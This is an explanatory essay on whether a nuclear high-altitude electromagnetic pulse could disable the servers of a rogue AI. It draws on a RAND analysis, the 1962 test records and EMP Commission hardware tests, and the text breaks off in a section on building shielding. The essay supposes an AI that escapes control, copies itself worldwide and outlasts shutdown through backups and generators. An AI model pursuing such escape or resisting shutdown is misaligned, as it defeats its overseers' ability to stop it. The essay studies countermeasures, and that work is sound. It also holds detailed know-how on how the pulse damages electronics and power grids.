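# Could a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Disable the Computers a Misaligned AI Runs On?

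## The proposal, the pulse and the five premises

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP, is the burst of electric and magnetic fields from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. The blast does not reach the people underneath, but the fields cover a wide area and can induce unwanted voltages in wires, circuit boards and power lines. The United States and the Soviet Union both observed this in their 1962 nuclear tests, and military planners have treated the pulse as a threat to electronics ever since. More recently, people discussing artificial intelligence have raised the idea of using the pulse against an AI. If an AI escaped human control and nobody could switch it off, a state might set off a HEMP to disable the computers it runs on.

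A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it affects. If its developer still controls the servers it runs on, the developer can shut them down without a nuclear weapon. The pulse is relevant only to a rogue AI, meaning a misaligned AI acting outside human control, and in practice only to the worst kind, which has copied itself onto many machines in many countries.

### Where the idea comes from

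The main public discussion of the proposal is a paper from RAND, an American research institute, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Michael Vermeer considers a pulse alongside two other drastic measures, shutting down the global internet and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue one. The idea was already public. Vermeer cites a July 2025 CNBC article by Kevin Williams for the suggestion that a pulse might serve as a last resort. The article's headline was a warning not to count on a "kill switch" to save humanity.

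Vermeer seems to have written more out of impatience with loose talk than out of liking for the option. He told the journalist Joshua Keating, for Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), that when the conversation turns to an AI out of control, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. He wanted to know whether anyone could carry them out.

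Vermeer considered only measures that might reach the whole globe and that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice. This excluded measures such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. He also set aside attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He dropped physical strikes on power plants and computing sites, as well as high-powered microwave weapons, because they seemed, on a first look, hard to scale up to the whole globe.

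He also assumed that the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that someone has already determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people in general and to the US government. In his scenario, the AI may have worked its way into important systems and may be able to keep itself going without human maintenance. Assuming that the danger has already been identified makes the pulse easier to justify, since in a real crisis the diagnosis could well be the hardest part, and a government that got it wrong would have crippled its own infrastructure for nothing.

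Even on these terms, Vermeer's answer was mostly no. He saw the attraction of a pulse, since few other measures would let a single country produce a worldwide and possibly permanent effect so quickly. But it would make sense only if four assumptions all held. He strongly doubted that they would, and concluded that HEMP "may not be a viable technical option" against a rogue AI. Yet in a later passage on combining several measures, he kept the pulse as an absolute last resort, especially where the AI has a strong hold on physical machinery. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a measure that probably would not work does not become more likely to work when the alternatives have run out.

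Vermeer calls the paper preliminary and exploratory, and it contains no new tests or simulations. Its account of the pulse relies heavily on a single 2010 report by Edward Savage, James Gilbert and William Radasky about the American power grid, not data centres. The paper is therefore useful for identifying what would have to be true for the proposal to work, but it is weaker evidence on whether any of those conditions hold.

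Vermeer found no existing technical tool that he expected to be reliable against an AI already spread around the world. He concluded that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters more than anything they could do afterwards. "We have only bad options left to us," he told Vox. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, broadly agreed, and was even more sceptical about using one AI to catch another. Vermeer thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction is improbable, but that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for.

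The gap he pointed to remains. Gruetzemacher (2026), one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, observed that a large literature covers how to keep AI systems under control, but very little covers what to do once control is lost. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were building emergency brakes, but researchers still did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

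### How the pulse arises

A nuclear explosion gives off gamma rays, which are very high-energy light, almost at once. Far above the ground there is almost no air to stop them, so the ones heading downward travel until they reach the upper atmosphere. There they knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons move in roughly the same direction as the gamma rays, at close to the speed of light, and the Earth's magnetic field curves their paths.

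A charge that moves along a curve gives off radiation. Here, an enormous number of charges begin to curve at nearly the same moment and keep pace with the gamma rays that freed them, so their radiation adds up to one sharp front. The pulse that reaches the ground resembles a radio signal, but it is very strong, very short, and spread across a broad band of frequencies.

The process also limits the field's strength. Each fast electron knocks many slower ones out of other molecules, which makes the air conduct electricity and partly short-circuit the field. The peak therefore levels off, so engineers can use a round figure of 50,000 volts per metre as the benchmark for a severe pulse. Vermeer points out that the field would be well below its peak over most of the ground the pulse reaches.

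All this describes only the first part of the pulse. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts by arrival time, called E1, E2 and E3. The parts have different physical causes and very different sizes.

| Part | Cause | Typical published size | Timing | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Electrons curving in the Earth's magnetic field | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Rises in about 2.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), over within about a microsecond | Electronics and the cables that feed them |
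| E2 | Scattered gamma rays, and gamma rays that neutrons produce | Around 100 volts per metre | From about a microsecond to about a second | Similar to nearby lightning |
| E3 | The explosion disturbing the Earth's magnetic field | Tens of volts per kilometre | From about a second to several minutes | Long power lines and their transformers |

E1 is measured in volts per metre and E3 in volts per kilometre, so an E3 field of 50 volts per kilometre is 0.05 volts per metre, a million times weaker than the peak of E1. E3 still matters because it lasts much longer and because power lines are long. Its effect resembles that of a severe solar storm, which also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through the grid. E2 gets the least attention of the three, mainly because much equipment already has some protection against lightning.

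### From a field in the air to a voltage in a machine

A field does a computer no harm until it produces a voltage and a current in something that conducts. Engineers call this coupling. For a short, straight conductor lying along the field, the sum is one multiplication:

voltage = field strength × length

Vermeer takes an example from Savage, Gilbert and Radasky. At the peak of E1, a conductor 1 centimetre long acts as a small antenna and picks up

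50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts.

Many chips work at around one volt, so 500 volts might permanently damage a small component connected to that conductor. But 500 volts is close to the worst case for a conductor of that length. It requires the conductor to line up with the field, the field to be at its peak, and nothing to shield the conductor, whereas most computers sit inside metal cases inside buildings. Vermeer adds that the outcome also depends on whether the device is switched on and what else its designers connected to it. The wave may interfere directly with some systems if its frequencies overlap with those of their internal clocks.

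The multiplication does not work for long cables. The front of E1 travels at the speed of light and covers about 75 centimetres in the 2.5 nanoseconds the field takes to rise. It reaches different points along a cable of many metres at noticeably different times, so the voltage at the end no longer grows in proportion to the length. A long cable still gathers far more energy than a short one, which is why Vermeer regards equipment on very long cables as more vulnerable, and why the wires going into a machine can matter more than its own circuits.

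The difference between short and long conductors is more extreme for E3. A field of 20 volts per kilometre produces 0.0002 volts across a centimetre, which is too little to harm a chip. Along a 100-kilometre transmission line it produces 2,000 volts, and it lasts long enough to drive a slowly varying current through the transformers at both ends. E1 therefore threatens an AI through its electronics, and E3 through its electricity supply. Vermeer based his analysis on E1 alone. He counted the damage from E3 mostly as harm to bystanders, though he noted that later work might treat the loss of power as part of the purpose.

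An upset is a temporary fault that a restart clears, while damage requires someone to repair or replace the part. The difference may not matter to a hospital in the middle of an operation, but it matters here because a server that crashes and restarts interrupts the AI for only a few minutes, unless people use that time to keep the server off.

### What the pulse would have to reach

An AI's computing base is everything it needs in order to run. The parts are:

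- chips, which do the calculations
- servers, which hold the chips together with memory, circuit boards and power supplies
- stored copies of the AI, which are very large files of numbers
- buildings
- power, from the grid or from batteries and generators on the site
- cooling, without which the servers soon overheat
- network links, both among the servers and to the outside world.

Policy analysts divide up ordinary shutdown mechanisms in a similar way. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) go through the possible switches at each layer of the technology an AI system depends on. The emergency shutdowns they describe, like those in refineries and chemical plants, let an organisation halt a process it believes is causing harm. A pulse would be a very unusual shutdown mechanism because nobody can confine it to one layer or one owner. It would strike the rogue AI's servers together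 with the phone exchange, the water pumps and the computers of the people trying to respond.

The parts of a computing base also fail in different ways. A server without power stops but may be undamaged. A copy of the AI on an unplugged drive can be kept without power or cooling, and needs a working server only to run again later. An AI that has spread widely needs only one complete set of parts somewhere, or several partial sets that it can connect. The number of dead machines after a pulse would therefore be a poor guide to whether the AI was gone.

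### The argument

People who bring up the pulse seldom say exactly why it would be a good idea. The case for it needs something like the following five premises.

1. The pulse would break or halt the machines the AI runs on.
2. Failing that, it would cut off their power and their network links.
3. The AI would lose enough of its computing base, for long enough, to end the threat or let people end it.
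4. People would lose less than the AI, and no nuclear war would follow.
5. No less destructive measure would do as well.

If all of this were true, a government facing such an AI would have a strong reason to use a pulse. Only one of premises 1 and 2 has to be true, so the argument can still hold if chips turn out to be tough, provided that the loss of power and links is enough to stop the AI. It fails if premise 3, 4 or 5 is false. The argument therefore requires (1 or 2) and 3 and 4 and 5, which makes four conditions. Someone who gave each condition a three-in-four chance, taking the earlier ones as given, would arrive at 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or a little under one in three, for the whole argument. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how an argument can sound plausible at every step and still be more likely to fail than to hold.

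The list takes its material from Vermeer's paper and rearranges it.

| What Vermeer's paper contains | Where it goes among the five premises |
|---|---|
| Assumption: a peak field would sufficiently damage or disrupt key electronics | Premise 1, with the question of how much is "sufficient" moved to premise 3 |
| Assumption: enough suitable weapons and delivery vehicles are available | Left out, and granted for the sake of argument |
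| Assumption: the attack would harm the AI's efforts more than humanity's | Divided between premise 3 (would the AI recover?) and premise 4 (what would people lose?) |
| Assumption: other nuclear powers would probably not strike back on a massive scale | Premise 4 |
| Remark: a pulse might disrupt the grid even where it left electronics intact | Premise 2 |
| Remark: where authorities can identify specific targets, other options would likely be better | Premise 5 |

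Taking the weapons for granted favors the proposal, so a failure elsewhere in the argument counts more heavily against it. The other big change is to give the power supply its own premise. Vermeer's paper treats it as a qualification to the point about electronics, although it may be the stronger half of the case. He thinks the effect of a pulse on electronics in real conditions is probably unknowable without setting one off, and that the buildings at large computing sites may shield the equipment particularly well. He says only that a pulse might be effective at disrupting the grid, but he has fewer reservations about that.

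Premise 2 is in tension with premise 4 because power lines serve everyone. If the pulse spares the servers and works by bringing down the grid, it works through the effect that hurts people most. A longer blackout would support premise 3 but make the comparison in premise 4 worse. A defender of the pulse would prefer to rely on premise 1, with a pulse that destroyed the AI's chips and left most of the grid standing, but Vermeer is least sure about that effect.

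The case for a pulse also depends heavily on how much the AI needs people. Vermeer's extreme case is an AI that may be able to survive without human maintainers. Such an AI might have shielded robots that the pulse barely affected, or might restore itself from backups. Vermeer warns that it would then be extremely counterproductive for people to have wrecked the communications, computers and power they needed to fight it. A blackout would do more damage to an AI that still needed human engineers to run the power stations and replace worn-out parts, because harm to the engineers would also harm the AI. But those engineers could also refuse to work or disconnect the machines, which weakens the case for a nuclear explosion. It is hard to describe an AI that is independent enough of people to justify a pulse but still dependent enough on ordinary infrastructure for the pulse to disable it permanently.

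Premise 5 has a similar problem with geography. The pulse is particularly appealing only if the AI is everywhere and no narrower measure can reach it. But Vermeer thought his assumptions were especially unlikely to hold when the effect had to be global. If a smaller effect would be enough and the authorities knew which machines mattered, he suggested they might simply cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

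Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They rate a cut from the grid "at best a weak backstop". One of their reasons favours the pulse, because officials might not be able to find the hardware, and a pulse over a wide area does not need an exact location. Their other reasons give it much weaker support. Backup generators that keep a data centre running after an official cuts its supply would also keep it running after a pulse took down the grid, unless the pulse disabled the generators too. A government prepared to set off a nuclear weapon over other countries is also unlikely to let legal doubts stop it from ordering a utility to cut the power. The pulse should be compared with whatever else that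 same government would be willing to do in the same emergency.

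## What the nuclear tests of 1962 showed

Premises 1 and 2 concern what a real pulse does to equipment, and the only public observations of this in civilian systems come from 1962. That year, the United States and the Soviet Union detonated nuclear weapons high above the Pacific and Kazakhstan, and some of the equipment below failed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, later collected the known cases. According to the IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2002), none of the reported effects came from a planned experiment. People noticed that something had stopped working, and engineers tried to explain it afterwards.

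### Starfish Prime and the Honolulu streetlights

On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States carried out the Starfish Prime test above Johnston Atoll, about 900 miles from Honolulu. The sky over Hawaii lit up, and some streetlights on Oahu went out. Newspapers reported that burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off and that a few other streetlights came on. Radio communications also failed for up to half an hour because the explosion had disturbed the upper atmosphere, not because it had damaged radios.

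The streetlights are the best-studied case. Charles Vittitoe reconstructed one of the failed circuits for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (1989). About 30 strings of lights failed, or roughly 1% of the lights on the system. A severe storm typically disabled about four strings.

The lamps in each string were wired in series, so the same current ran through all of them. A small fuse, made of two lead disks with a thin gap between them, sat across the transformer that fed the string. If the voltage rose too high, a spark jumped the gap and melted some of the lead. The current then flowed through the fuse instead of the lamps, and the whole string went dark. A worker could repair the fuse in about five minutes by filing the disks clean and putting them back. No lamps broke, but city records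 list 23 fuse repairs. The foreman recalled many more failures and said his crews had skipped some of the paperwork.

Vittitoe estimated that the field in Honolulu was about 5,600 volts per metre, a ninth of the 50,000-volt benchmark. The street he studied ran almost in line with the pulse's direction of travel, which let the voltage build up along the wires. He first calculated a voltage of 84,000, far more than the fuse could withstand. He then allowed for the reflection from the ground, which cancelled much of the pulse, and for how the voltage divided where the wires branched. This reduced his estimate to about 950 volts at a fuse that should have failed at 1,000 to 1,200. The circuit's ordinary supply voltage could have raised the total to the failure point on some strings of streetlights but not others, which would explain why only a few went out.

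The result fits the outcome perhaps a little too well, since Vittitoe already knew that most of the lights had survived. *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident* (1988), the conference version of his study, put the voltage above the fuse's threshold rather than at it. He had good reason to revise the calculation, because between the two versions he learned that the fuse hung about four metres below the transformer. He did not claim that his analysis was rigorous, and he thought too many details of the 1962 wiring had been lost for a rigorous one to be possible. He did rule out the main rival explanation, that the flash had fooled the light sensors that switched the lamps. Those sensors had built-in delays, and a witness on a hillside saw no lights switch off.

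The 1% figure may also understate how vulnerable the fuses were. Only some of the lights were on circuits of this kind, and fewer still may have run at the highest permitted voltage. Vittitoe speculated that if one in ten of these circuits ran at that voltage, the failures would amount to 15% of the circuits at risk.

Most other things in Hawaii kept working. Mario Rabinowitz writes in *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* that telephones, radio and television stayed in full operation, and that the power company reported no broken lines or opened circuit breakers. Rabinowitz worked at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body. He relied partly on two witnesses whom Vittitoe also used, so on this point the two accounts are not independent.

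Later accounts tend to describe more damage. HDIAC, an American defence information centre, states that circuit breakers opened. In *Electromagnetic Pulse Attack Would Devastate Hawaii* (2017), a state emergency official recalled the test and said that such a blast "shuts down power and phones". Popular accounts also mention a failed microwave telephone link between the islands, but Vittitoe does not mention this failure, and it does not fit well with Rabinowitz's statement about telephones.

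The test also damaged several American military satellites, according to computer.rip's *Street lighting and nuclear war* (2021). This damage is separate from the pulse's effects, because a high-altitude explosion also leaves a belt of fast electrons trapped around the Earth, which can harm satellites long after the pulse is over. In the case against a rogue AI, the belt matters mainly as a harm to bystanders under premise 4.

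### The reports from Kazakhstan

The Soviet tests of October and November 1962 took place over land with long telephone lines and industrial towns. Most of the civilian damage came from one test, on 22 October. Few people outside the Soviet defence establishment knew about the damage until 1994, when Vladimir Loborev, who directed a Russian defence ministry institute, described it at a conference in Bordeaux. In *Soviet Test 184*, Jerry Emanuelson traces the reports to their sources. The quality of the documentation varies widely.

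The best evidence comes from an overhead telephone line about 500 kilometres long. It was protected by gas-filled tubes, which divert a sudden high voltage, and fuses, which cut off an excessive current. In *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)*, Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues (1998) calculated the fields that reached the line and the voltages and currents they produced. They compared these with the measured behaviour of the tubes and fuses to work out which part of the pulse had caused which failure.

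As Emanuelson explains the findings, E1 produced up to 28,000 volts on the line and set off all the tubes, which were nominally rated at 350 volts. It apparently did not blow the fuses, because even a very large current does not melt a fuse in a few millionths of a second. E3 then drove a much smaller current of about 4 amperes, but the fuses were rated at 1 ampere and the current kept flowing until they all blew.

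The main public source on the buried cable and the power station is a memo of a 1995 meeting at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *US-Russian meeting* (Seguine, 1995) records what Loborev and his colleague Valery Kondrat'ev told the Americans, mostly through interpreters. The cable was about 1,000 kilometres long and lay 90 centimetres underground in a sheath of lead and steel tape. Kondrat'ev blamed the late part of the pulse, which can penetrate soil. But he also said that the cable system had switched itself off and someone had to reset it by hand, so this was an upset rather than damage.

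The cable may not have been a power cable. Emanuelson calls it one but adds that its length seems impossible for a single alternating-current line. Seguine's diagram lists it under telecommunications lines, which would explain the length.

The reported damage to the power station has the least documentation. Seguine's memo refers to "Destruction of power supply at Karaganda" and adds that fuses burned. Emanuelson found several sources for a fire at the city's power plant, but almost no details. The memo's phrase was the only support he found for the claim that the plant was destroyed, and he could not find out whether Karaganda had another power plant.

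The Russians also reported damage to military diesel generators, often some time after the explosion. According to Loborev, the pulse punctured the insulation at a weak point, and the generator's own voltage then burned through it. This report deserves more attention because data centres commonly keep backup diesel generators, though the public accounts do not include how many of the Soviet machines survived.

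Seguine's memo gives the slow field as about 12 volts per metre, which is hundreds of times the usual published range and is probably a mistake for volts per kilometre. It also dates the main test a day late. More seriously, Kondrat'ev said that the lines he had discussed were the only ones monitored. He presumed that others had failed too, but his account doesn't provide enough information to calculate a failure rate.

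### The dispute over what the cases prove

Rabinowitz thought the tests were reassuring. He wrote that many countries lay within sight of the Soviet explosions, yet none had reported power or communication outages. He concluded that a single burst was very unlikely to black out the United States, if it could at all. He posted the paper online in 2003, but its newest reference dates from 1987, seven years before Loborev spoke in Bordeaux. The failure of the telephone line alone refutes his claim about outages.

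Rabinowitz's other argument has held up better. Many accounts in the 1980s applied the 50,000-volt benchmark to the entire United States. He calculated that such a pulse would carry six times as much energy as the gamma rays available to produce it. Using a standard handbook's figure of about 1% for the share of that energy that goes into the pulse, he found that it would carry 600 times as much energy as the gamma rays could supply. This is a strong objection to a uniform field at the benchmark level, though it does not rule out a severe field over a smaller area.

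Rabinowitz went further and doubted that so many electrons could radiate in step, which is the core of the standard theory. The Russians at Livermore called his views "quite radical and controversial". The disagreement is small for Hawaii, though. Rabinowitz's formula gives about 3,200 volts per metre at Honolulu's distance, and Vittitoe thought his own figure of 5,600 could be wrong by a factor of two.

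Rabinowitz's critics reply that Hawaii was an easy test because the field there was weak, the island's power lines were too short for E3 to have much effect, and the equipment was rugged by modern standards. William Radasky, who runs a company that specialises in the subject, writes in In Compliance's *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards* that decades of simulator tests have found unprotected digital electronics more vulnerable than older analogue equipment. He adds that the American government has never released information about some of the effects that scientists noted in 1962. The EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat, disagreed with Rabinowitz and warned in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) that a single attack might shut down a large part of the grid in the exposed area.

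The tests do not establish that either. The Kazakhstan reports describe particular lines and machines. None of the public accounts describes a regional blackout, but they don't settle whether one happened. Emanuelson gives the magnetic disturbance near Karaganda as 1,300 nanoteslas per minute, a measure of how fast the Earth's field was changing. The solar storm that brought down Quebec's grid in 1989 reached 480. If the grid around Karaganda mostly stayed up, that would be good evidence for Rabinowitz, and if it collapsed, he was badly wrong.

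The tests provide very little evidence about premise 1 of the rogue AI argument, because nothing exposed to the pulses resembled a modern server. They support premise 2 more, because the best-documented failures happened to long wires or the devices protecting them, and long wires still carry power to data centres. But the only repairs with detailed public records took five minutes each.

### Evidence since the tests stopped

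In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, in *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects* (1977), noted that researchers had collected only limited data before the treaty and had since relied on underground tests, simulation and theory.

Tests on actual hardware are the best evidence available today, because engineers can see directly whether the equipment fails. One method is to put a device inside a simulator, a large structure that produces a field like that of E1. This works well for small devices with short leads. But the IEC warns that the simulated field is realistic only over a few metres to a few tens of metres, whereas the real one is nearly uniform over tens of kilometres. No simulator reproduces every angle at which a pulse might arrive. Engineers can therefore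 use a simulator to find out whether a particular machine survives a particular field, but not what happens when the machine is attached to a long power line.

Engineers fill that gap by injecting a pulse straight into the cable. Sandia National Laboratories' *Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Trip Coils* (2020) describes tests on the electromagnets that open circuit breakers. Pulses of 20,000 to 80,000 volts made sparks jump at the leads, but the coils still worked. Bowman, Baca and Guttromson (2022), in *EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers*, tested another component as part of a campaign to find what it takes to damage the critical parts of a generating station.

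Injection is the better method for testing anything on a long cable, and simulators are better for testing the device itself. Injection requires testers to calculate beforehand what voltage a real pulse would produce, and it doesn't show how failures would combine. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) credits EPRI with useful injection tests on protective relays, the devices that detect faults and order breakers to disconnect a line. But it objects to the next step, from relays that malfunction one at a time to a grid in which many malfunction together.

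Solar storms rank next. They are the only events since 1962 to have put something like E3 through entire working grids, including their operators and ageing transformers. Quebec's grid went from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds, which no laboratory could have demonstrated. But a storm has no E1, so it cannot show how a grid would respond to E3 moments after E1 had hit its control electronics. A storm can also last for hours, giving transformers much longer to overheat, whereas E3 from the main Soviet test peaked after about 20 seconds and faded over the next minute or so.

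Computer models are the weakest evidence, although they are the only way to study a whole region under all three parts of the pulse. Vittitoe modeled one street with one type of fuse and a known outcome, and his estimate still fell from 84,000 volts to 950 volts as he added detail. A model of a national grid needs similar details for a vast number of components, and usually nobody can check the result.

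Tesche, Barnes and Meliopoulos (1992) had studied the effects of E3 on power lines for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At Livermore, Fred Tesche proposed running the laboratory's models on the Soviet lines to see whether they predicted the failures. Loborev liked the idea but wanted equal numbers of authors from each side and an equal exchange of data, and he needed permission from Moscow. The 1998 paper on the telephone line came from his institute alone.

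A full-scale test would require setting off a real pulse over a modern region with everything connected and switched on, which would cause the damage that people want to predict. The closest substitute is the unpublished data from 1962, most of which Emanuelson believes the Russian defence ministry still holds. Releasing it might settle what happened at Karaganda, but the data covers only equipment from 1962.

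## Whether the pulse would break chips and servers

None of the equipment that failed in 1962 contained a microprocessor, so the evidence for premise 1 has to come from laboratories. Official warnings are too broad to help. *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a web page from CISA, the American agency that oversees infrastructure protection, warns that any unprotected electronic system might be harmed by the pulse itself or by damage to other systems it depends on. That warning covers both servers that burn out and servers that only lose power, but power loss belongs to premise 2.

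### Two routes into a server

A pulse can reach a server's circuits in two ways. The field can pass through the building and the server's metal case and induce voltages in the circuit boards, which engineers call a radiated threat. It can also induce a surge in a cable outside the case, and the cable carries the surge in through a socket. Engineers call this a conducted threat. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* (2020) describes a different test for each, with a simulator for the field and direct injection for the surge.

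The conducted threat is usually the greater one, because cables make much better antennas than circuit boards do. According to EPRI, 99% of the energy in the benchmark E1 pulse lies at frequencies between 10 kilohertz and about 100 megahertz. Waves in that range are at least about three metres long. A conductor picks up little energy from a wave much longer than itself, so circuit-board tracks, which are centimetres long, pick up much less than power and network cables, which run for metres. Long waves also pass poorly through small holes, such as the ventilation slots in a server's case.

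CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), which Vermeer cites on shielding, put the surge on an unshielded mains line at 1,000 to 50,000 volts at the wall socket, compared with at most about 500 volts across a centimetre of conductor. They describe small handheld devices as relatively immune unless they have a long antenna or a power cord attached. In the tests behind the guidelines, cordless telephones failed at about 4,000 volts because the mains adapter broke, but the handset did not break.

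Like that adapter, a server's power supply and network ports would receive the surge first, and might fail before much of it reached the processors. A burnt-out network card takes a server offline, but a technician can replace it, and the processors and stored files may be unharmed.

### What the EMP Commission found

The most relevant public tests of computing equipment are nearly two decades old. The EMP Commission found that there had been little testing of modern electronics, so it paid for its own tests and summarised them in its 2008 report. It tested four control systems of the kind that run power stations, power lines and pipelines. Inside, these systems look much like desktop computers, with circuit boards, chips and sockets for cables. Engineers ran the systems in a pulse simulator, raised the field in eight steps and checked the equipment after each pulse. They also injected pulses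 into the cables of control equipment and desktop computers. Other tests covered telephone networks, including the servers and routers that help manage them.

| Equipment | Result the EMP Commission reported |
|---|---|
| Control systems | All failed at some point. Some needed only a restart, others new parts |
| Desktop computers and the terminal units of control systems | More prone to upset or damage than anything else in the injection tests |
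| Serial ports, an older type of socket | Particularly vulnerable, even at very low levels |
| Ethernet equipment, the usual hardware for wired networks | Serious faults and damage at low levels, which required repair or replacement |
| Softswitches, computers that route telephone calls | Some restarted by themselves |
| Servers and routers in telephone networks | No separate results in the summary, which gives a replaced Ethernet card as its example of lasting damage |

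The Commission wrote of the control systems that "every system tested failed when exposed to the simulated EMP environment", but not every failure stopped the equipment. Within one system, the same pulse could damage one port, disturb another and leave a third working. Some equipment kept running but gave false information, such as a display that showed a switch as on after someone had turned it off. False information could be dangerous in a power station, but it would do little to stop a rogue AI, because the machine would still be computing.

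The Commission was also looking for the level at which failures begin. Raising the field step by step will usually produce a failure eventually, so the result does not show what share of machines would fail in a given field. The Commission described the levels for control systems and desktop computers in words such as "low" and "moderate" and left the details to separate reports. For the injection tests, it typically had only one or two samples of each type of device.

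The simulator's pulse lasted longer than a real one, which probably made the tests too harsh, but its chamber was too small for long cables, which made the tests milder. The Commission calculated that a 200-foot Ethernet cable would pick up about seven times as much current as the 25-foot cable in the tests. It estimated currents of roughly 100 to 700 amperes on typical Ethernet cables, and the faults in its tests appeared at the lower end of that range.

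Once failures began, they rose quickly as the field grew stronger. The Commission's crude rule of thumb was that doubling the field increased the damage about tenfold. Halving the field would therefore prevent about nine-tenths of the damage, so even a wall that blocked only half the field would be valuable. The Commission noted that few control systems had any such protection, since many of them sit in remote huts and thin metal boxes. Data centres are usually more substantial buildings.

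In the telephone tests, the softswitches that restarted by themselves suffered only an upset, while the Ethernet card that needed replacing was damaged. In an intermediate case, the hardware is intact but stays frozen until a person restarts it. That would help against a rogue AI if people could get to the machine and chose not to restart it.

For telephone networks as a whole, the Commission expected a weak pulse to cause mostly temporary faults in landline equipment, lasting minutes to hours. It expected a strong pulse to degrade service for days to weeks, because some equipment would need manual repair and so many people would be trying to call. Tests had shown that desktop computers were vulnerable, but the Commission assumed that the large routers at the core of the network would survive strong pulses with at most temporary effects, and it wanted further tests to confirm this. Those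 routers are expensive, densely built machines with fibre connections, and they resemble the equipment in an AI data centre more than a desktop computer does. The Commission is known for its alarming view of the pulse, yet it was fairly optimistic about the hardware most like an AI's.

### Later tests and the missing one

Later publications add some numbers, but little on hardware closer to what an AI would run on. In 2010, William Radasky and Edward Savage wrote a report for Metatech, the company Radasky runs, on deliberate electromagnetic interference. It gives susceptibility levels for a computer motherboard under different pulses and describes an Ethernet card that a 500-volt pulse damaged through its cable. The card was a type dating from the 1980s, and the pulse was one that engineers use to imitate lightning on telephone lines. The case confirms that a modest surge can destroy a network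 port. But such a pulse is slower than E1 and delivers more energy at the same voltage, so 500 volts is a poor guide to the voltage E1 would need to do the same damage.

The CISA guidelines give thresholds for equipment on a 100-foot Ethernet cable, which they attribute to testing. Upset, such as a crash, begins at 5 amperes, and damage begins at 10, only twice the current. If the EMP Commission measured current in the same way, its estimate of 100 to 700 amperes is at least ten times the damage threshold. An ordinary office computer on a long copper cable in a wooden building would then probably lose its network port at the peak of a severe pulse.

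These figures come from a small group of specialists. Radasky was a principal author of the CISA guidelines, contributed to the EMP Commission's work and led the IEC committee that wrote the civilian standards. He also co-wrote, with Savage and Gilbert, *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (2010), the report Vermeer relies on most. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among separate teams would be, though the overlap doesn't make the figures wrong.

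EPRI, a more independent source, has exposed electronic devices to simulated pulses of up to 50,000 volts per metre, but it tested the grid's own equipment. In 2020, it still listed "end-use equipment", meaning whatever customers plug in, as a subject for future research.

A search found no published HEMP tests of modern servers or AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of an AI's calculations. Companies or defence agencies may have unreleased results. Przesmycki and Wnuk, who study the effects of powerful electromagnetic fields on information systems, write that manufacturers are reluctant to let anyone publish data on how easily their systems fail. They add that results differ greatly with the design of the system and the set-up of the test, so even a good test of one server might not apply to the next model. The IEC similarly reports that by no means every exposure in the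 older cases it collected caused a failure, and that the layout and shielding of the equipment could change the result.

Without a test, we can only compare a modern server with the machines that engineers did test. Some differences make it more vulnerable. Its chips work at lower voltages and have much finer structures, so a smaller stray voltage can disturb or damage them. Przesmycki and Wnuk list falling signal levels among the reasons modern systems fail at lower exposures. A server in a data centre is also switched on and connected almost all the time. Some AI racks connect their accelerators with many copper cables, which are short but bring a conductor close to the chips.

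Other differences favour the server. It usually has a closed metal case and sits in a metal rack, and many of its longer network links are fibre. But many servers and network switches still have a serial port for maintenance, which did badly in the Commission's tests and has largely disappeared from desktop computers. An accelerator has no direct connection to a long cable, so a surge would have to get through the power supply and then the voltage regulators on the board to reach the chip.

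Vermeer notes that modern electronics also have protection against static electricity. A spark from a person's finger can reach thousands of volts and rises about as fast as E1, so designers add small components that divert it before it reaches a chip. Vermeer warns, however, that the degree of protection varies widely. Some servers undergo more demanding tests. Mike Moore of the manufacturer Dell writes in *Computing on the Edge* that a server certified for telephone networks typically faces more than 60 electrical and electromagnetic test cases. For example, it must withstand voltage surges without damage and resume work afterwards. Moore is describing his own company's products, and none of the tests he describes is a HEMP test, but the standard is higher than the one a desktop computer from the early 2000s had to meet.

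The processors and accelerators therefore seem more likely to survive than the power supplies and network ports around them. But this is an inference from server design, and a single unexpected weak point in a common server model could make it wrong.

### What a building keeps out

The field outside a data centre is not the field its servers would experience. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and the conversion is

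field inside = field outside × 10^(−dB/20).

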